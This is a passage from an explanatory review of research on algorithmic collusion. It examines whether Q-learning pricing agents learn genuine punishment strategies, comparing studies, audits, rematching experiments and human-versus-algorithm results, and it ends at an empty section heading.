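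| Exploration decay $\beta$ | Win-stay, lose-shift possible from round | Pairs ending in win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 123,086 | 54% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 12,309 | 46% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,231 | 16% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 123 | 1% |

Starting the random-choice rate at 0.292, so that win-stay, lose-shift was possible from the start, didn't help either. Convergence was still slow, and only 36 percent of pairs reached it. The share of pairs in a punishing equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, although in theory more patient firms find collusion easier. A likely reason is that long-run values become very large when future profits are barely discounted, and exploration ends before the estimates in the table can catch up.

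This slowness matters to a firm whose agents learn in the live market. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1 percent of the discounted total, and the agents are still pricing almost at random at that point. In the journal version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". The slowness matters less if firms train their agents in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggested, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market and the firms' rivals.

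### What has been proved

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that a Q-learning agent can move from always pricing low to win-stay, lose-shift when it plays against a copy of itself that shares its table. The proof holds even without exploration, but it requires *optimistic* starting values, meaning that the table initially overestimates what some untried choices are worth.

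The steps are easy to follow with the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.95:

1. Both copies charge low every round. The value of charging low after both charged low sinks towards $0.2229/(1-0.95) = 4.46$. If the untried high price in that row started with a higher value, the copies eventually switch to it.
2. They now charge high after both charged low, but still charge low after both charged high, so prices alternate. The value of charging low after both charged high sinks towards 5.57. If the high price in that row started above 5.57, the copies switch there too.
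3. They are now playing win-stay, lose-shift. The value of staying at the high price moves towards 6.75, and they have no reason to change again.

So the agents raise their prices because the low price has earned less than they had estimated, and no agent has to be punished along the way. With a little exploration and a small learning rate, the agents still provably reach, with high probability, either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy from step 2. In simulations, cooperation disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2. Agents that used a small neural network instead of a table also learned win-stay, lose-shift, after some initial training against a random opponent.

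The proof depends heavily on the shared table, because two copies with one table always switch together. This removes the timing problem that hindered many of den Boer and colleagues' pairs. The proof also depends on the starting values. With those that den Boer and colleagues took from Calvano and colleagues, the high price starts with a value of 4.56, which is enough for step 1 but not for step 2. Without exploration, two copies would then get stuck alternating between high and low prices.

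Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, drop the shared table and allow any number of firms and prices. Their agents explore by drawing prices with higher estimated values more often, and stop exploring at a fixed deadline. The firms then charge a given high price forever if every firm's table meets two conditions at the deadline:

- The high price has the highest value in the row for the most recent prices and in the row where everyone charged the high price.
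- In the row where everyone charged the high price, no other price has a value above $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$, where $\pi^C$ is a firm's profit per round when all charge the high price.

The second condition is necessary because repeatedly charging the high price moves its value towards $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$, or 6.75 in the two-price market. If the table's value for a price cut were 7, the agent would eventually try the cut. Both conditions concern only the values in the table, so when they hold, the agent never learns whether a cut would actually be very profitable.

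Chica and colleagues also show that firms can reach this state from a table of zeros. If every firm draws the high price in every exploratory round, the value of that price grows while the value of undercutting stays at zero, and prices lock in without any punishment. The probability of this is positive, but their lower bound on it is tiny (at most about 1 in 50,000 for two firms with 15 prices), so the result doesn't show that such lock-in is common. The same argument also applies to the competitive price. Lock-in of this kind is a poor explanation for the 15-price experiments, where random choice alone updated each cell about 20 times. After that much exploration, a low value for undercutting more plausibly reflects what happened when the agent tried it.

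How the agents would respond to a deviation depends on the rest of the table. If the high price has the top value in every row, they ignore a cut, and their policies aren't an equilibrium unless the high price is already a one-round equilibrium. If the Nash price has the top value in every row except "everyone high", they play grim trigger, which is subgame perfect when firms are patient enough. Chica and colleagues describe a third kind of table, in which firms drop to the Nash price after a cut, then climb back step by step, much as the 15-price agents did. They prove what each kind of table implies, but not how often learning produces it. Nearly all the rows that would contain a punishment are still blank on the path they use to prove lock-in from zeros.

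### Do people punish in the same way?

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning agents with people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a player earned 50 for undercutting the other, 12 for being undercut and 25 if both defected. The versions combined three payoffs for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95). For people, the discount factor was the chance that the game would continue for another round. The researchers ran four versions with 240 participants and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments.

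People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the algorithms 0.35 percent. At a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, people cooperated 88 percent of the time and the algorithms 60 percent. When random choice updated each cell about 1,000 times instead of 20, the algorithms cooperated more than people in the two versions most favourable to cooperation, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

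People and the algorithms also punished differently. Where cooperation was common, 83 to 95 percent of people used grim trigger, tit-for-tat (which copies the other player's last move) or a close variant. The algorithms sometimes learned tit-for-tat but almost never grim trigger. They mostly used either win-stay, lose-shift, which people didn't use at all, or the alternating policy from Bertrand and colleagues' proof, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. Two agents that use win-shift, lose-shift cooperate in only half of all rounds, and an opponent can easily exploit either of them.

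The choice of punishment may explain some of the gap in cooperation. At a reward of 32, undercutting gains 18, while one round of mutual defection lowers the payoff by only 7. By the formula given earlier, win-stay, lose-shift therefore can't deter undercutting at any discount factor, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as an equilibrium at this reward with a discount factor of 0.95. Grim trigger can deter undercutting at this reward once the discount factor exceeds 0.72. With extensive exploration, 92 percent of the algorithms always defected at this reward with a discount factor of 0.95.

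Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, however, found that two algorithms sustained higher prices than two people in a pricing game with identical products and six possible prices. The most successful algorithms again played win-stay, lose-shift. Werner had searched 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration for agents that were profitable and hard to exploit, whereas the prisoner's dilemma study took its baseline settings from Calvano and colleagues. The games also differ, so it's hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the tuning.

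In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, each algorithm trained with a single partner, while people changed partners between games. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained algorithms in groups of ten, pairing them at random for each new game. Cooperation fell below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main strategy sustaining cooperation. Frequent restarts with the same partner changed little, which suggests that changing partners mattered, although the groups of ten also trained for longer. One possible explanation is that if two agents can learn a policy only by switching to it at the same time, they are unlikely to learn it when each keeps meeting partners at different stages of learning.

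## Is the price war really a punishment?

Both sides accept that a forced price cut sets off a short price war, and that the agent that made the cut usually ends up worse off. They disagree about whether the price war keeps prices high or is just something trained agents do whenever prices depart from their usual pattern.

### Price rises set off price wars too

A firm that raises its price above the settled level helps its rival. If both agents charge 1.78 and one moves up to 1.925, its own profit under the demand formula falls from 0.32 to 0.26, while its rival's rises to about 0.40. The increase is already unprofitable for the firm that makes it, so no punishment is needed to deter it.

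Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price rises also set off price wars. They also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and retaliate against departures from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the agents had a lower range of prices to choose from, partly below the Nash price, and they then retaliated against moves up towards it. In that market the price war helps to keep prices low, so it is hard to see the same behaviour as a device for keeping them high.

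Theory allows rules that respond to departures from the high price in either direction, such as the grim trigger that Chica and colleagues analyse. Epivent and Lambin describe this behaviour as admissible in equilibrium, though they question how closely it resembles human collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that an agent which also punishes price rises is still colluding genuinely, but they find it puzzling that agents learn this by trial and error. The two-price experiments, in which retaliation was left over from an early competitive phase, suggest a possible explanation. If something similar happens with 15 prices, a rise and a cut both lead to rows that still hold low prices from that phase. The agents would then retaliate against both without having learned anything about rises. This would also explain why the direction of the shock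 matters so little, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

### A price war outside equilibrium

den Boer and colleagues attack the forced-deviation test with a counterexample from the two-price market. Suppose that two firms have learned these policies:

| Last round's prices | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | high | high |
| Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | low | low |
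| Firm 1 high, firm 2 low | high | high |
| Both low | high | high |

Both firms charge the high price until a researcher forces firm 1 to cut. Both charge the low price in the next round and return to the high price in the round after. The cut costs firm 1 as much as it would against a rival playing win-stay, lose-shift, so it is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. This pattern reproduces both the drop and return in prices that Calvano and colleagues observed and the loss to the deviator.

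The two policies are still not an equilibrium. If firm 2 cuts its price, firm 1 keeps charging the high price. Firm 2 could therefore undercut in every round and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, 9 percent more, for as long as firm 1 kept its policy. Firm 2 charges the high price only because it hasn't learned that undercutting is more profitable.

Forcing each firm in turn to cut its price would expose the problem with this pair, because firm 2's cut meets no retaliation. The example still proves that other deviations can be profitable even when one price cut is not. A researcher can check every deviation when there are only two prices, but den Boer and colleagues could not repeat their enumeration with 15 prices, because the number of possible pairs of policies then has 530 digits.

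They also objected that the 2020 study mostly reported averages, which could hide sessions with no price war. Later work has largely settled this. Frick looked at individual runs of a faster learning method and found that prices dropped and then returned in every run that reached equilibrium play. The pattern also appeared in about 20 percent of the runs where the tested cut was profitable, so it can occur where it is too weak to deter even a one-round cut.

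### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the 15-price market for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and ran a series of tests on the same fixed policies.

The replication first confirmed the original result. The average collusion index was 0.668. After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from about 1.78. In 98 percent of pairs, the agents returned to exactly the same prices or price cycle as before the cut, after 4.7 rounds on average.

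When the researchers instead forced one agent up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, a fall of roughly 0.27 and nearly as large as after a forced cut. Ordinary competition doesn't explain this fall either, since the most profitable one-round reply to the monopoly price is higher, at about 1.66. The result reproduces Epivent and Lambin's finding on a large scale and has the same limits as evidence. It shows that the rival responds similarly to rises and cuts, but a punishment rule doesn't strictly need to treat them differently.

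The researchers also paired each trained agent with a scripted grim-trigger opponent, which keeps its price high until the agent undercuts it and then charges the Nash price permanently. Play started at a cooperative price, but 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) undercut the opponent within four rounds. Against nine scripted opponents, the average collusion index was only 0.155, and it was no higher than 0.22 even against one that always charged the monopoly price.

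So the agents have no general ability to recognise an opponent that punishes, but this doesn't show whether they punish. Pairs settle on different prices, and an agent that settled on 1.70 with its partner is off its usual path when play starts at 1.78. If its rule is to cut its price after any departure from that path, it will undercut there. With learning switched off, it also can't find out that this opponent never stops punishing.

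For each agent, the researchers took its settled price as given, recorded how it would respond to each possible price of its rival, and compared these responses with the most profitable one-round replies. The rank correlation averaged 0.18, with individual values from −0.70 to 0.84. This confirms that the agents' behaviour away from settled play is erratic, but it is weak evidence against punishment, because a grim trigger that charges the Nash price after any departure wouldn't match the one-round best replies either.

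The audit's pivotal test concerns the return to high prices. Once both policies are fixed, last round's prices determine the next ones. With only 225 possible states, play must eventually repeat itself, whatever the policies are. The researchers traced play from every state and found that in 914 pairs (89 percent) it always ended in the same pattern, either steady prices or a cycle, so prices in these pairs would return to that pattern after any disturbance.

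For a baseline, they filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values and ran the same test:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Resting patterns per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the main pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns after a forced deviation | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that end at a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

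Even agents whose tables hold meaningless values usually return to their earlier prices after a defection, so the return is poor evidence of a learned strategy. Training makes the return faster and more reliable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have learned a resting point that play returns to wherever it starts, rather than a rule that punishes defection.

Punishment can still occur when prices return to a single resting point from every starting state. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift deters price cuts, and two agents that use it also return to the high price from all four states. The resting point determines where prices end up, but deterrence depends on how much the agent that cut its price loses before prices get there. Finding a single resting point therefore removes one argument for punishment but doesn't rule punishment out.

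A table with 225 rows is large enough to hold a punishment rule. The researchers showed this by writing two such rules into tables of that size. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperates. The second does the same, but also charges the Nash price whenever its own last price was the Nash price, so punishment continues once it starts. Against a rival that undercut for five rounds, the first rule punished for five rounds and then resumed cooperating, while the second never resumed. The learned tables have none of the clean structure of these two, though that alone doesn't show that their responses fail to deter undercutting.

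### The deviation that pays

The audit's most important result is that a one-round price cut followed by a return to the old policy was unprofitable in 946 pairs (92 percent), so by this measure the price war does deter cuts. On average, the cut raised profit by 0.035 in the round it was made and reduced it by a discounted total of 0.208 afterwards.

An agent could exploit its partner without going back to its old policy. With the partner's policy fixed, finding the best response is a single-agent problem with 225 states, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved it exactly for each of the 2,048 agents. The best response raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by as much as 93.7 percent. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

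Both results can hold at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner responds to a price cut by dropping to 1.54 for several rounds, but that its table would have it charge 1.93 next round if the deviator charged 1.47 now. A deviator that returns to its old policy never charges 1.47 at that point, so it faces only the price war. A deviator with access to the partner's table could charge 1.47 to trigger the 1.93 price, then undercut that very high price.

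The size of the average gain suggests that something like this happens often. By the demand formula, an agent in a pair that has settled on 1.78 would earn only about 10 percent more if it could undercut forever without any response. To gain 17.5 percent in such a pair, it has to steer its partner into states where the partner charges more than usual. The best plans therefore seem to exploit erratic entries in the partner's table, so the gain can't be interpreted simply as the profit from undercutting a rival that fails to retaliate.

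The researchers conclude that high prices are "not enforced; they are merely undisturbed". Each agent has accurate beliefs about settled play but wrong beliefs about what would happen outside it, which it never corrects because it has stopped exploring. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The audit's rematching test fits this account, since high prices mostly collapse when agents are paired with partners they didn't train with. So does earlier work on learners whose estimates become coupled without any threat.

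This is strong evidence that the price war wouldn't deter an opponent that knew the agent's policy. It is weaker evidence of what kept prices high during training. Late in training, agents mostly try a single random price and then return to their policies. When they choose at random 2 percent of the time, an agent makes two random choices in a row only about once in 2,500 rounds. The one-round cut, which an optimiser would never choose, is therefore nearly the only deviation the agents try, and retaliation makes it look unprofitable. So retaliation could have helped to keep prices high even though there was a profitable plan that neither agent discovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allow for this, saying they don't deny that retaliation has a stabilising role against naive deviations.

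They support their explanation with a further experiment that varied the number of available prices. More prices mean more states, so the same amount of exploration covers each state less thoroughly, and coordination should weaken. With two million rounds of training, the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With 100 or more prices, nearly all pairs ended up at the same level.

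The last two figures have a simpler explanation. An agent's table has a million cells with 100 prices and eight million with 200, and each round of training updates only one of them. Agents trained for two million rounds have hardly begun to fill such tables. If the tables start with the values used in the 2020 study, an agent that has learned nothing charges the best price against a rival that sets prices at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate this price as about 1.58, which corresponds to a collusion index of 0.24. The results for the finest grids may therefore show what agents charge before learning, in which case they are weak evidence about whether learned coordination is fragile.

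Results from the 2020 supplement support the same conclusion. When Calvano and colleagues trained agents with 100 prices until their policies settled, the profit gain was 70 percent and the forced price cut was unprofitable in 98.6 percent of sessions. By comparison, two firms at a collusion index of 0.24 would have a profit gain of only about 37 percent.

### Genuine or spurious?

The main reply to the critics is that prices fall when punishment can't work. In the 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion *genuine* if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and *spurious* if agents charge high prices only because they miss opportunities to earn more. They accept that Q-learning can produce either, and argue that the outcome depends on how the agents explore.

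They compared two methods in a market where the firms sell identical products at a cost of 1 and customers pay up to 2. Agents using the first method try prices at random, less and less often, as in the 2020 study. Agents using the second method never choose at random. They start with overly high estimates of what each price will earn, so when an agent tries a price, its estimate for that price falls and it moves on to another. Economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had used this second method and found high prices among agents that couldn't have been colluding.

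The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each setting. Without memory, the only equilibrium is to charge one step above cost, about 1.07. Agents that explored at random almost always settled at that price and never more than one step above it. Agents with optimistic starting values settled at much higher prices.

The researchers then gave the agents one round of memory and varied the discount factor. With optimistic starting values, prices stayed high even when the agents gave almost no weight to future profits, so the threat of later retaliation can't have been the reason. With random exploration, impatient agents priced competitively, and prices rose with patience until the agents earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits. The patient, randomly exploring pairs punished forced deviations, but the pairs with optimistic starting values and without memory or patience did not.

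The comparison across discount factors is more convincing than the one between agents with and without memory, because agents with memory have much larger tables. Impatient agents with memory have the same large table as patient ones and still price competitively, so a large, imperfectly explored table is not enough to produce high prices. As in the 2020 study, though, changing the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn.

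The audit's results don't rebut this argument, because all its agents had a discount factor of 0.95. An account based on resting points still has to explain why patient agents settle at high prices and impatient ones near cost. Punishment could explain this difference, even if the punishment that agents learn has gaps.

How agents explore doesn't by itself separate genuine from spurious collusion. In the 2020 supplement, Calvano and colleagues report a run with a discount factor of 0.95 in which every cell started at 10, more than any price could earn, and the agents never chose prices at random. The profit gain was 97.8 percent, and the forced price cut was unprofitable in 95.1 percent of sessions. So optimistic starting values, which cause spurious collusion among impatient agents, can lead patient agents to policies that pass the standard test for punishment.

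The audit's account doesn't require a smooth return to the resting point, so the overshooting after a small cut, which defenders of the punishment reading also cite, doesn't count against it.

A second audit from October 2026, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), reached the opposite verdict on the same game and classed the Q-learning agents as punishing. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced a price cut in the copy and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. A rival that maximised only its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. The Q-learning rival lowered its price by 1.30 per unit, and the deviator lost money.

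The two audits agree about what the agents do but apply different standards for punishment. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it exceeds the competitive reply and makes the tested cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also require that the best available deviation be unprofitable. The price war is a punishment by the first standard and an incomplete one by the second, because it works against the one-round cut but not against a well-informed opponent.

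### Half the sessions or one pair in 1,024?

One disagreement is about numbers, and definitions of punishment can't settle it. Both teams fixed one agent's policy and asked whether the other was playing a best response, but their answers are far apart:

| | 2020 study | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the main experiment | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| End of training | Policies unchanged for 100,000 rounds | After two million rounds |
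| Both agents best-respond in settled play | 50.5% of pairs | 0.1% of pairs |
| Average profit lost by not best-responding | 0.2% | 17.5% |

Training can't account for most of the gap. The audit restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds and stopped at a fixed time, which may have left some policies unfinished. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without restarts and with the original stopping rule. The forced cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs is a small sample, but the average loss in the 2020 sessions was 0.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so five similar pairs would be unlikely to average a gain near 10 percent by chance.

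That leaves the calculation itself. Let $F$ be the partner's fixed policy, $\sigma$ the agent's own learned policy and $s'$ the state that follows when the agent charges $p$ in state $s$. A full best response uses the values

$$Q^{*}(s,p) = \pi(p,F(s)) + \delta \max_{p'} Q^{*}(s',p')$$

where the agent is free to choose the best price in every later round. A more limited check lets the agent change its price once and then return to its learned policy:

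$$Q^{\sigma}(s,p) = \pi(p,F(s)) + \delta\, Q^{\sigma}(s',\sigma(s'))$$

If no single change is profitable in any of the 225 states, then no plan involving several changes is profitable either. But checking only the states that occur in settled play can miss a profitable plan that runs through other states. Based on their reading of the published procedure, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the 2020 study checked only the states that occur in settled play, and that both results are therefore correct.

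The 2020 texts support both readings. In the paper, Calvano and colleagues say they obtained the true values by solving a system of linear equations. This fits the limited check, because the maximum in the first formula would make the system nonlinear. But they also say they started from the equation containing the maximum and derived best responses to the rival's strategy. In the supplement, they define the loss as the gap between an agent's payoff and the highest payoff it could get by best-responding to its rival. Taken literally, this is the same comparison as in the audit, so the two results contradict each other.

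The average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 states, also reported in the 2020 study, doesn't settle the matter. If it measures the gain from a single change, an agent that made this gain in every round could accumulate up to 36 percent, because a steady stream is worth 20 times one round's amount at a discount factor of 0.95. A total gain of 17.5 percent would then be quite possible. If it measures the gain from a full best response, it fits the rest of the 2020 results just as well, because the deviator loses 3 to 4 percent from a forced cut and would recover only about half of that by playing perfectly afterwards, so cutting would still be unprofitable.

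There is some outside evidence that trained agents can be exploited. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud found that when one of two colluding algorithms retrains alone, it learns new strategies that exploit the other's collusive behaviour. This is more consistent with the audit than with the 2020 claim that even a very clever opponent could gain little, but it doesn't show which calculation the 2020 study used.

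The conflict is unresolved but should be easy to settle. Calvano and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that their simulation code is public, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the same of their code and trained tables, so someone could run both calculations on the same pairs. If about half the pairs are in equilibrium under the limited check and almost none are under the full one, the audit's interpretation is right, and the 2020 figure means only that no one-round deviation is profitable in half the sessions. If both calculations give about half, the audit's 17.5 percent must come from an error or from some difference in training that its five extra pairs didn't remove.

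## Do the results hold for other rivals, markets and algorithms?

The dispute so far is mainly about how agents treat the partners they trained with, usually in a market with two identical firms. A firm that used such an agent would face a rival the agent had never played, probably in a less orderly market, and might want a method that learns faster than tabular Q-learning.

### Meeting a stranger

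Calvano and colleagues gave new partners to agents whose policies had settled, switched off exploration and let the agents keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell at once from 85 percent to about 20 percent, which the researchers took as a sign that coordination is almost completely specific to a pair. The profit gain then recovered, and the agents settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a level somewhat below the old one. Switching exploration back on restored the old level. The recovery curve tracks only profits, so it doesn't show whether the new pairs also learned to retaliate.

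Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched off learning as well. They used the standard market with 20 prices instead of 15 and trained agents at eight cost levels between 1 and 1.7. They raised product quality along with cost, so the Nash and monopoly prices changed but the profits at those prices stayed the same. When agents played with their training partners, they had profit gains (which the paper calls a collusion index) of 70 to 87 percent and retaliated after a forced price cut. When they played with agents that had trained separately under identical conditions, the profit gain dropped to around zero and stayed there however long they played.

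Eschenbaum and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning each agent had learned responses that worked with only one partner. They show two pairs of agents that settled on the same high price but reacted very differently to the same price cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on a larger scale, with 2,000 random matchings of their trained agents. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4 percent of the matchings. If two firms both charged the price that corresponds to 0.134, their profit gain would be about 22 percent, close to the initial drop in the 2020 study. When only agents that had settled on the same price were matched, the index still fell to 0.138. Two such agents would stay at their shared price if they started there, but their responses no longer lead to it from most other starting points. After a forced price cut, the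 new pairs showed no visible price war, because prices were already scattered around the Nash level.

More seems to carry over to new rivals when agents condition on less information. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) studied firms that choose quantities and see only the last market price. Their tables had 555 cells instead of 3,375, and agents kept about half of their profit gain as soon as they were rematched.

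| Study | Learning after rematching | With training partner | Just after rematching | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | on | 85% profit gain | about 20% | somewhat below 85% |
| Calzolari and colleagues | on | 75% profit gain | about 40% | above 60% within a few thousand rounds |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | off | 70–87% profit gain | about 0% | about 0% |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | off | 0.669 collusion index | 0.134 (long-run average) | no change possible |

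Eschenbaum and colleagues went further and let each agent see only its own last price. In the higher-cost markets, the agents still earned almost the same high profits with a stranger as with their training partner. The researchers describe this as robust collusion and suggest that firms could achieve it by coordinating how they design their agents. But an agent with a fixed policy that can't see its rival's price can't respond to a price cut, so these agents charge supracompetitive prices without retaliating.

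### Does the agent keep learning?

An agent that a firm trains in a simulation and then freezes is like the audit's agents, whose prices against an unfamiliar rival start close to the Nash level and stay there. A firm that lets its agent keep learning may see a recovery, but it loses real profits in the meantime. In the 2020 study, the recovery took tens of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 40,000 rounds would take about four and a half years, and at one every 15 minutes, about 14 months.

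Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the frozen test is the relevant one, because firms would train their agents before deploying them. Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms would stop the learning entirely. When they let their rematched agents keep updating without exploring, profits returned to a high level, but they thought the recovery was too slow to be practical.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked what kind of agent a firm would choose if it knew that the agent would face an opponent it had not trained with. They trained 1,000 Q-learning agents in pairs and sorted them by how well they did with their training partner and against an opponent that best-responds to them. Each firm then chose a type of agent and a learning rate, and the agents played for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. When the firms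 had equal costs, the researchers found one pair of choices from which neither firm would want to deviate, with a profit gain of about 70 percent. They found another stable outcome, in which firms mix several types, with a gain of about 50 percent.

These recoveries are much faster than the one in the 2020 study, but they may have little to do with what the agents learned in training. Luo and colleagues had rescaled the agents' tables to start with optimistic values, which make agents explore. Agents with randomly filled tables, the same optimistic values and a high learning rate reached about 65 percent against each other with no training. When firms could also choose agents with more pessimistic values, they did, and profits were lower. The researchers found no evidence that agents in their trained pairs would retaliate in ways that were rational for them, and they suggest that realistic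 collusion may not depend on threats of such retaliation.

### More firms and unequal costs

Calvano and colleagues also changed the market and trained new agents from scratch each time. The average profit gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. The agents still retaliated, and their retaliation tended to be longer and harsher than with two firms. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although groups of three or four have colluded more in some later experiments.

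The theory of collusion predicts a decline as firms are added, but some of the decline here comes from poorer learning. An agent's table grows from 3,375 cells with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, but the researchers kept the exploration setting the same. Random choice visits each cell an estimated 20 times on average with two firms and about once with three, and with four it reaches fewer than one cell in twenty. When the researchers let three firms explore more, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 percent.

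Economists usually expect unequal costs to make collusion harder, because the firms have to agree on how to share the profit as well as on the price level. In the 2020 study, unequal costs made only a modest difference. Halving one firm's cost lowered the profit gain to 76 percent, and cutting it to a quarter lowered it to 71 percent. The less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the gain. Maximising joint profit would have required shifting sales to the efficient firm, and the other might then have earned less than under competition. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated about as easily as they did with equal costs, but on a less profitable arrangement.

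Luo and colleagues found that high profits did not last when one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, a much smaller gap. The low-cost firm did best with an agent that had learned to price fairly competitively and hardly adapted afterwards. The high-cost firm chose agents that are hard to exploit. In the 2020 experiment, both agents used the same settings and trained together for as long as they needed. The short horizon can't fully explain the difference, since equal-cost firms reached high profits in 10,000 rounds. A firm with a cost advantage seems to have little reason to pick an agent that cooperates, and the 2020 experiment didn't let firms choose their agents.

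Eschenbaum and colleagues offer some support for this. When one of their frozen agents met a rival whose cost differed from that of its training rival, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average. The remaining gain went mainly to the lower-cost firm, so it is weak evidence of coordination.

### Uncertain markets

In the 2020 study, random shifts in demand lowered the profit gain from 85 percent to 80 percent when they were small and to 70 percent when they were larger. The profit gain fell further, to below 60 percent, when Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time. Once play had settled, both agents best-responded in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, and retaliation was so mild that a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Profits still stayed well above the competitive benchmark despite the weaker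 deterrence.

In these markets, agents could always see what their rivals had done. Calzolari and colleagues removed this information, using a 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on their total output and on demand, which is randomly high or low in each round. At about a third of the possible prices, an agent cannot tell whether its rival produced more or demand was weak.

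The average profit gain was 76 percent when demand was random and agents could not observe each other's output. It was 80 percent when they could, and 84 percent when demand was also constant. After adjusting for the smaller tables of agents with less information, the researchers estimate that the missing information reduced the gain by about 9 percentage points. With much larger swings in demand, the reduction was about 17 points.

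The agents raised their output after any low price, even one caused only by weak demand. In the pricing experiments, critics saw such indiscriminate retaliation as a reason to doubt that it was punishment. Green and Porter's theory gives agents in this market a reason to retaliate this way, since a rival could overproduce unnoticed if they tolerated low prices when demand was weak.

An agent that remembers only the last price can't count how many rounds a price war has lasted, yet the price wars ended. On average over 1,000 sessions, the agents raised output after a low price, but not by enough to keep the price that low. The next price was therefore a little higher, the response to it a little milder, and so on until output returned to its old level. Individual policies varied a great deal. The researchers plot how agents respond to a forced increase in output but don't report how often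 the increase lost money, so the evidence for retaliation is stronger than the evidence for deterrence.

Costs that change over time would create a similar problem for agents that set prices. If one firm's cost falls and it lowers its price, its rival must work out whether the cut is a deviation or a reasonable response to the lower cost. Calvano and colleagues left lasting cost changes to future research.

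Learning time would matter less in financial markets, where millions of rounds can take place in days or even hours. Calvano and colleagues caution that their results can't be applied directly to these markets, because supply and demand need a different model and traders typically have less market power than sellers of goods. But they argue that even a modest effect on prices could bring large extra profits and so concern competition authorities.

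### Finer price grids

The 2020 study and the audit seem to have found different effects of giving agents more prices to choose from. In the 2020 study, going from 15 prices to 100 lowered the profit gain only from 85 to 70 percent, while in the audit the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

Some of this gap comes from the difference between the two scales. For two firms that charge the same price, a profit gain of 85 percent corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.65, and one of 70 percent to about 0.49. So the finer grid reduced the 2020 agents' price increase over the Nash level by roughly a quarter, a larger proportional drop than in their profit gain.

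Most of the rest probably comes from the audit's fixed training time, which left the larger tables nearly unfilled. The spread of the results supports this. Pairs that learn to coordinate end up at many different prices, but the standard deviation of the collusion index across pairs fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100.

Even the 2020 figure may be too low, since Calvano and colleagues didn't increase exploration to match the larger table. The range of prices also matters. When the researchers extended the grid down to just below cost, the profit gain fell but stayed above 60 percent.

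### How fast can agents learn?

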